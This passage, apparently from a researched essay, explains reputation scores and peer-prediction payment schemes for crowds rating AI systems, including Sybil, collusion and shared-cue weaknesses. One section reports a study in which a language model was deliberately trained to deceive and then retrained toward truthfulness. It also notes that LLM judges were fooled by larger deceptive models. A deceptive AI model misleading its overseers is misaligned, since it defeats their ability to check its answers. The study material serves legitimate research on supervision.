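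Some disadvantage for newcomers is deliberate. If new accounts started with a good score, a dishonest provider could cheat its customers and return under a new name. Kamvar and colleagues therefore wanted newcomers to earn their reputation through repeated good behaviour. Loiseau mentions an entry fee as another way to stop people discarding a bad record.

AgentValve includes such a fee. Its operators choose a few trusted agents, called TrustRoots, and a new provider can pay one of them a non-refundable fee for a link of the same value. A $10 fee lets buyers risk up to $10 on the provider. The provider can then earn more trust through good service. New buyers can make their first purchase through a TrustRoot without any links of their own. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting new buyers with a list of approved providers. Both solutions make newcomers depend on someone's initial choice of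 whom to trust, much as EigenTrust depends on its pre-trusted members.

### Large buyers and dissatisfied ones

Scores based on money give big spenders more influence. Of the 813 buyers in Anduin's test, the top 79 accounted for 91 per cent of spending. The flow rules partly limit this influence. If the first of the two other buyers in the earlier example had paid each service $800 instead of $8, all three scores would be the same, because the target buyer's own $4 still sets the limits. But a rich attacker can split money among many accounts. Under summed flow, 100 accounts that each paid both services $4 would raise the score by 400.

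Counting payments instead of dollars would reduce the advantage of large purchases, and it was slightly more accurate in the tests. But attackers could then gain influence with many tiny payments, each costing little more than a transaction fee.

A payment also doesn't show whether the buyer was satisfied. Anduin's records include no complaints, so a customer who pays for a useless answer raises the provider's score as much as a satisfied one. In about 51 per cent of buyer–provider pairs, the buyer made only one payment. Some of those buyers may have needed the service once, and others may have regretted the purchase. The proof that fake services can't score highly excludes payments from honest buyers, on the assumption that they indicate genuine service, so it doesn't cover a fraudulent provider that has already attracted real customers.

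Repeat purchases are better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues counted the number of different days on which a buyer paid a provider, the share of buyers whose next provider ranked first rose from 22.8 to 25.5 per cent under amplified flow. Faking such a history takes time as well as money. But a program may keep buying from a poor provider because nobody has checked the provider's work. The test also measures how well the scores predict buyers' next choices, so ranking an unreliable provider first would count as correct if the buyer chose it next.

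### Different scores for different users

If a score depends on whom a user trusts, two users can get different scores for the same system. In the earlier example, someone whose only colleague is P would see a score of 3 for the worthless product Z, while someone whose only colleague is Q would see zero. Neither score is an estimate of Z's reliability, and a website couldn't publish either as the crowd's verdict.

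Different scores can be useful when people want different things. A lawyer and a programmer, for example, could reasonably rely on different people's experience of the same chatbot. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do and lets groups with incompatible tastes coexist. But if an AI agent steals its users' passwords, everyone needs the same warning, including people with no links to the victims.

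A public body could publish one score for everyone to use by calculating trust from a fixed list of hospitals, universities or testing laboratories. It would have to choose the list carefully, because a dishonest member could pass trust to any number of fake accounts. In EigenTrust, pre-trusted members can remain anonymous, which makes them harder to bribe or impersonate, but anonymity also prevents everyone else from judging whether they deserve their position.

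## Paying users to report honestly when answers cannot be checked

Weighting users by their payments or connections does not give them a reason to check an AI system's answer before judging it. One remedy is to pay users for honest judgements. This is fairly easy if the truth eventually comes out, for example when a program passes or fails its tests. If it never does, an operator can only compare users' reports with each other, and users can exploit that.

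### When the outcome becomes known

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people maximise their expected pay by reporting the probability they really believe. Under the quadratic rule, a user states a probability q that an answer is correct. With a maximum of $1, the user gets

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and 1 − q² if it is wrong

If the user really believes that the probability is p, averaging the two payments with weights p and 1 − p gives

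expected pay = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term of the expected payment depends on the report, and it is zero when the reported probability q equals the user's actual belief p. Someone who believes an answer has a 0.80 chance of being correct expects 84 cents for reporting 0.80, 80 cents for claiming certainty and 75 cents for reporting 0.50. A simpler rule that paid q dollars for a correct answer and 1 − q dollars for a wrong one would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect 68 cents for reporting 0.80 and 80 cents for claiming certainty.

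Under the quadratic rule, small lies lose people little money. Reporting 0.90 instead of 0.80 loses only one cent on average. The rule also assumes that people care only about their average pay, but many dislike risk. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of pay would report about 0.74 instead of 0.80, because a less extreme report makes the payment more predictable. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) shows how to measure people's attitudes to risk and correct their stated beliefs. In an experiment on beliefs about stocks, the correction reduced inconsistencies in people's probabilities but did not eliminate them.

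### Influence as the reward

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes an algorithm that rewards accurate raters with influence instead of money. It is designed for recommender systems, which predict what a particular user will think of an item. Each rater's opinion moves the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the algorithm calculates whether that move made the prediction more or less accurate. Raters who have improved past predictions can move later ones further.

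Suppose the current prediction is 0.60 that a user will find a chatbot's answer correct, and a new rater wants to raise it to 0.80. If the user finds the answer wrong, this change would increase the squared error from 0.36 to 0.64. But a new rater with an allowance of 0.01 can add at most that much to the error, so the prediction rises only to about 0.608. If the user finds the answer correct, the squared error falls by about 0.0065 and the rater's allowance grows by the same amount, to about 0.0165. A rater who follows the crowd by repeating the current prediction earns nothing, because the error does not change.

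Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explain that no rater's total harm can exceed their total help by more than their starting allowance. With allowances of 0.01, an attacker with 100 fake accounts can add at most 1 to the total squared error across all items. This limits the damage from someone who earns influence with hundreds of honest ratings and then misuses it. But squared error counts every item equally, so an attacker could earn influence on harmless questions and use it on a dangerous one. The algorithm also measures only a rating's immediate effect, so an attacker could submit ratings designed to mislead later predictions.

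To provide this protection, the algorithm ignores much of what honest newcomers know. The information lost grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts, so protecting against 10,000 accounts instead of 100, with the same limit on total damage, roughly doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami prove that some loss is unavoidable, since a lucky guesser at first looks just like an expert. A system that could withstand unlimited fake accounts would have to ignore honest raters completely.

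The user also has to recognise a good answer eventually. If most users never notice that an answer cites an invented court case, raters gain influence by predicting that users will approve of the answer.

### Paying for agreement

In peer prediction, a rater's pay depends on how their reports compare with other raters' reports. Suppose 80 per cent of an assistant's answers are reliable, and two users, A and B, judge the same answer separately. A user who checks an answer judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time. If both check and report honestly, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, so if each is paid $1 for agreeing, each can expect 82 cents. If A finds a fault, B will find one too about 65 per cent of the time, so A can expect to earn more by reporting it than by hiding it.

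Unfortunately, A and B can do better by marking every answer "reliable". They then always agree, so they earn $1 each time without having to judge the answers. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone. Economists call it uninformative because the reports don't depend on the answers.

When users are paid for agreeing with each other and faults are rare and hard to spot, a user may earn less by being honest, even if the other user is honest. If 95 per cent of answers are reliable and users judge them correctly 80 per cent of the time, someone who thinks an answer is unreliable has only a 30 per cent chance that the other user will agree. The payment would therefore encourage that person to report the answer as reliable.

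Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, turn one user's report into a prediction about another's. For example, if user A reports "unreliable", the method might predict a 30 per cent chance that user B will also say "unreliable". If A reports "reliable", that chance falls to 21 per cent. The method then pays A for the accuracy of the prediction under a proper scoring rule, so A does best to report honestly even when B will probably disagree.

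With the quadratic rule and a maximum of $1, A gains less than a cent by reporting a suspected fault instead of hiding it, although the operator can increase all the payments. The operator also needs to know how often the answers are reliable and how accurate the users are, which is much of what the crowd was supposed to reveal. Even with that information, the uninformative equilibrium remains. In this example, honest users would earn about 82 cents on average, while users who always said "reliable" would earn about 96 cents.

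### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use several tasks to remove the reward for blind agreement. In the simplest version, A and B both judge one answer, and each also judges a different answer that the other has not seen. The payment is

reward = agreement on the shared answer − agreement across the two different answers

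Each term is 1 if the two marks match and 0 if they don't. In the first example, where 80 per cent of answers are reliable and users who check are right 90 per cent of the time, honest users say "reliable" 74 per cent of the time. Their marks on two unrelated answers therefore match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5 per cent of the time. With $1 for each unit of reward, the average payments are:

| What A and B do | Agreement on the shared answer | Agreement across different answers | A's average reward |
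|---|---|---|---|
| Both check and report honestly | 82% | 61.5% | 20.5 cents |
| Both always say "reliable" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both say "reliable" at random 74% of the time | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0 |
| A always says "reliable" and B is honest | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| A reports the opposite of the truth as A sees it, and B is honest | 18% | 38.5% | −20.5 cents |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that checking carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. If everyone swapped "reliable" and "unreliable", they would earn as much as if they had reported honestly. But even a small chance that the other rater is trustworthy makes honesty essentially the only equilibrium. The operator doesn't need to know how accurate the raters are and needs only a few per answer.

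The reward for checking shrinks as faults become rarer. In the second example, where only 5 per cent of answers are unreliable, honest users would earn 3.4 cents on average. If checking an answer takes time worth 10 cents, the operator would have to roughly triple all payments to make checking worthwhile.

Luck also affects what users earn, since a single reward is $1, zero or −$1. In the first example, if everyone else were honest, a user who always said "reliable" would earn more than an honest user over ten ratings about one time in six. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes treat such variability as a question of fairness and compare it across payment rules, using three million peer assessments by students on edX, an online course platform. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding $1 to every payment so that nobody loses money, but this does not reduce the role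 of luck.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, requires two things from each rater: an answer and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain, an answer's score is

score = log(share of people who gave the answer / average share that people predicted)

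The average is a geometric mean. Raters earn a separate score for accurate predictions. An answer gets a positive score if it is more common than people predicted. The surprisingly popular rule uses the same comparison to pick the right answer, but here it is used to pay raters.

Users earn more by reporting honestly because they treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. Suppose a user notices that a cited court case doesn't exist. She expects 30 per cent of users to notice, but thinks that those who missed it will predict that only 5 per cent will. She therefore expects the geometric mean of the predictions to be about 8.6 per cent. On these figures, "unreliable" should score log(0.30/0.086), or about 1.25, and "reliable" about −0.21, so she does best to report the fault even though she expects to be in the minority.

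The operator doesn't need to know in advance how common faults are. But raters have to make an extra prediction for every judgement, and the theorem assumes that they all start with the same beliefs, update them perfectly and expect others to be honest. It also assumes a crowd large enough that one person's answer hardly changes the result, and few chatbot answers are rated by that many people.

### Experiments that favoured payment

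Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of those was wrong, though sometimes by honest mistake. Some participants earned more for higher truth-serum scores, some for each item they claimed to recognise, and some for both. In the first experiment, the truth-serum bonus was $25 for each person in the top-scoring third, and the payment for each claimed item was 10 cents. In the second, the payment for each claimed item was 25 cents, and participants saw what they had earned after every answer.

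| Payment | Invented items "recognised", first experiment (133 people) | Second experiment (117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither incentive | 20% | 24% |
| For each item claimed | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

Participants in the first experiment heard that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had published the method in *Science*, so they may have been responding to that assurance instead of the formula. The second experiment is better evidence of the formula's effect. Over 60 items, people who had both incentives became about 18 percentage points less likely to claim invented ones, which suggests that they learned from the payments. In a third experiment, 27 people got the same kind of payments without an explanation or a request to be honest. They claimed 19 per cent of the invented items and also improved during the survey.

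Prelec invented the method, so independent tests would be more convincing. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) provides some other favourable evidence. It compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform and found that the two methods could perform similarly. Peer prediction suits a wider range of questions, because a market needs an outcome that settles the bets.

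### An experiment in which payment backfired

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports much less encouraging results from a test of a different peer-prediction rule. Almost 2,000 online workers played a game about Halloween sweets. There were two types of house, one giving out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly received a sweet from the same house, without knowing its type, then claimed to have one kind of sweet or the other. In most versions, three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see one another's past claims.

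The researchers tried four rules that paid players by comparing their claims, and one that paid everyone the same amount:

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, highest pay for agreeing on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | All players claimed M&M's in about 46% of games |
| Three players, equal pay for agreeing on either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | All claimed gummy bears in 36% of games |
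| Four players, identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Four players, low pay for identical claims | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| One player, flat pay | $0.90 | – | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first two rules, about 5 per cent of games or fewer ended with everyone honest. Players coordinated without talking to one another. When agreeing on either sweet paid the same, they usually chose gummy bears, the more common one. The last two peer-prediction rules removed the incentive to make identical claims, but most players still did not become honest. Under the third rule, more than half played almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the complicated payment table rewarded.

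Gao and colleagues did not test Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, under which identical claims would have earned nothing. But their third and fourth rules suggest that people may not become honest just because identical claims pay less than honesty. Under the third, players could still earn more than they would by being honest if three claimed one sweet and the fourth claimed the other, which paid three of them $1.50 each and the fourth $0.90. Seeing that honesty pays may also matter. Weaver and Prelec's participants either were told that it would or could see what each answer earned. Gao's players learned only that they could claim either sweet and that nobody could check.

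### Language models as raters

Language models can also take part in peer prediction, either as raters or as the systems under test. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train models without an answer key. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model is to give its answer, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing a second model's. The second model's score is

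score = log(probability after seeing its answer) − log(probability before)

An answer that raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6 scores log 3, or about 1.1, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 scores about −0.7. The idea is that only honest, informative answers help predict what others will say.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to be deceptive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. They also tested the usual alternative, in which one model judges another's answers directly. These judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction worked even when the models were more than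 100 times the expert's size.

This is promising for AI systems too capable for their users to check, but the theory requires either that the models share expectations or that the pool of models and experts is large and diverse. Today's models may not be diverse enough, as their shared mistakes on the Colombian law test suggest. If one model's mistake helps the expert predict another's, the first model gets a high score for it. For example, if the probability the expert gives to the second model's mistake rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the first model scores 1.5, more than the honest answer in the example above.

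### Raters who share a misleading cue

Users can also make the same mistake, such as judging an answer by its fluency, which they can see at once, instead of checking whether it is correct. Suppose 70 per cent of answers sound fluent, fluency is unrelated to reliability, and each user correctly judges whether an answer sounds fluent 95 per cent of the time. If everyone reports fluent answers as "reliable" and the rest as "unreliable", two users' reports match 90.5 per cent of the time when they judge the same answer and 56.5 per cent of the time when they judge different answers. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they earn 34 cents on average for judging fluency, compared with 20.5 cents for checking facts.

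If everyone else judges answers by fluency, a single rater who checks facts earns nothing on average, because they agree with the others no more often on shared answers than on different ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that only an answer's true quality makes raters agree. The payment encourages raters to judge by something they can all see, and style may be easier to see than truth.

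Comparing some ratings with an expert's would help, but a few comparisons at ordinary pay are not enough. When compared with an expert who is always right, a user who checks facts earns 25.6 cents on average, and one who judges fluency earns nothing. If experts checked 5 per cent of answers, those comparisons would have to pay about 25 times the normal rate before checking facts earned more than following a crowd that judged fluency. That calculation ignores the time it takes to check facts.

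Weaver and Prelec's experiments include a small example of a shared cue. Most of the invented items fooled fewer than 20 per cent of people in the truth-serum group of the second experiment. But 54 per cent claimed to recognise "interjunction", which resembles the real word "interjection", and 43 per cent claimed to recognise an invented third *Sister Act* film. Paying for honesty barely changed those figures, probably because most of these people sincerely believed they had come across the items.

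### Collusion and outside stakes

Raters who can communicate can coordinate on even an implausible cue. They could agree to say "reliable" whenever an answer has an even number of words. Their marks would always match on the same answer and match half the time on different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would pay them 50 cents each time the system paired them. If the other raters are honest and the system pairs people at random, colluding pays better than honesty once colluders make up about 29 per cent of raters. If checking costs honest raters 10 cents, about 15 per cent is enough. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know whom the system will compare them with, but a group can still agree on a code for all its members to use.

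A Sybil attack makes collusion easier, because one person can control all the accounts. An open registry such as ERC-8004 would suit peer prediction poorly, since most rated agents there have few ratings and accounts cost almost nothing. The scheme would suit a panel of people whose identities the operator has checked, although they could still collude.

Raters may also gain more from a false report than the scheme pays for an honest one. In the first example, someone who finds a fault but says "reliable" loses about 79 cents on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, if each unit of reward is worth $1. That might be enough to discourage laziness, but it would not discourage a developer with a product to sell, or the bettor on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard who could afford to spend almost $16 on each rigged vote.

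Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty the more profitable choice. In their first experiment, someone who claimed to recognize every item would have gained $4.17 more in recognition payments than the average honest participant, while a one-in-three chance of the $25 bonus was worth $8.33. Their results therefore show that a truth serum can outweigh a smaller incentive to lie, but not what happens when lying pays more than honesty.

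If enough people lie, the formula may begin to reward lying. Weaver and Prelec calculated how the truth serum would have scored answers from the group that was paid only for claiming to recognise items. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, and denying it 0.08. False claims would have scored higher because people in that group exaggerated more than they expected others to, which made such claims more common than predicted.

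### Volunteers and flat pay

Many of the crowds that judge AI systems are unpaid, including Chatbot Arena's voters and Community Notes contributors. Gao and colleagues' experiment is a reason to be careful about paying them according to how their answers compare with other people's. Two thirds of the players on flat pay were honest throughout, compared with 15 to 20 per cent under three of the four peer-prediction rules. All the players earned money, so the drop in honesty came from how the payments worked, not from payment itself. Paying people according to what others say may lead them to report strategically instead of honestly.

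The comparison is imperfect because the players on flat pay were alone and so could not coordinate. Honesty also took no effort, because players only had to repeat which sweet they had received. The researchers suggest that peer prediction may work better where being truthful takes more effort than behaving strategically.

Judging an AI system can take more work than reporting which sweet one was given. Someone paid a flat rate to check whether a court case exists may assume it does to save time, without meaning to deceive anyone. Peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's, could motivate that person to look the case up, but it could also teach a whole crowd to judge answers by how fluent they sound.

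An operator could find out which effect is stronger by randomly assigning raters to flat pay or peer prediction and including answers that experts had already checked. About 900 independent judgements of those answers from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 80 and 85 per cent accuracy. The trial should run long enough for raters to learn how the payments work, because many of Gao's players reported honestly at first and changed their strategy later.
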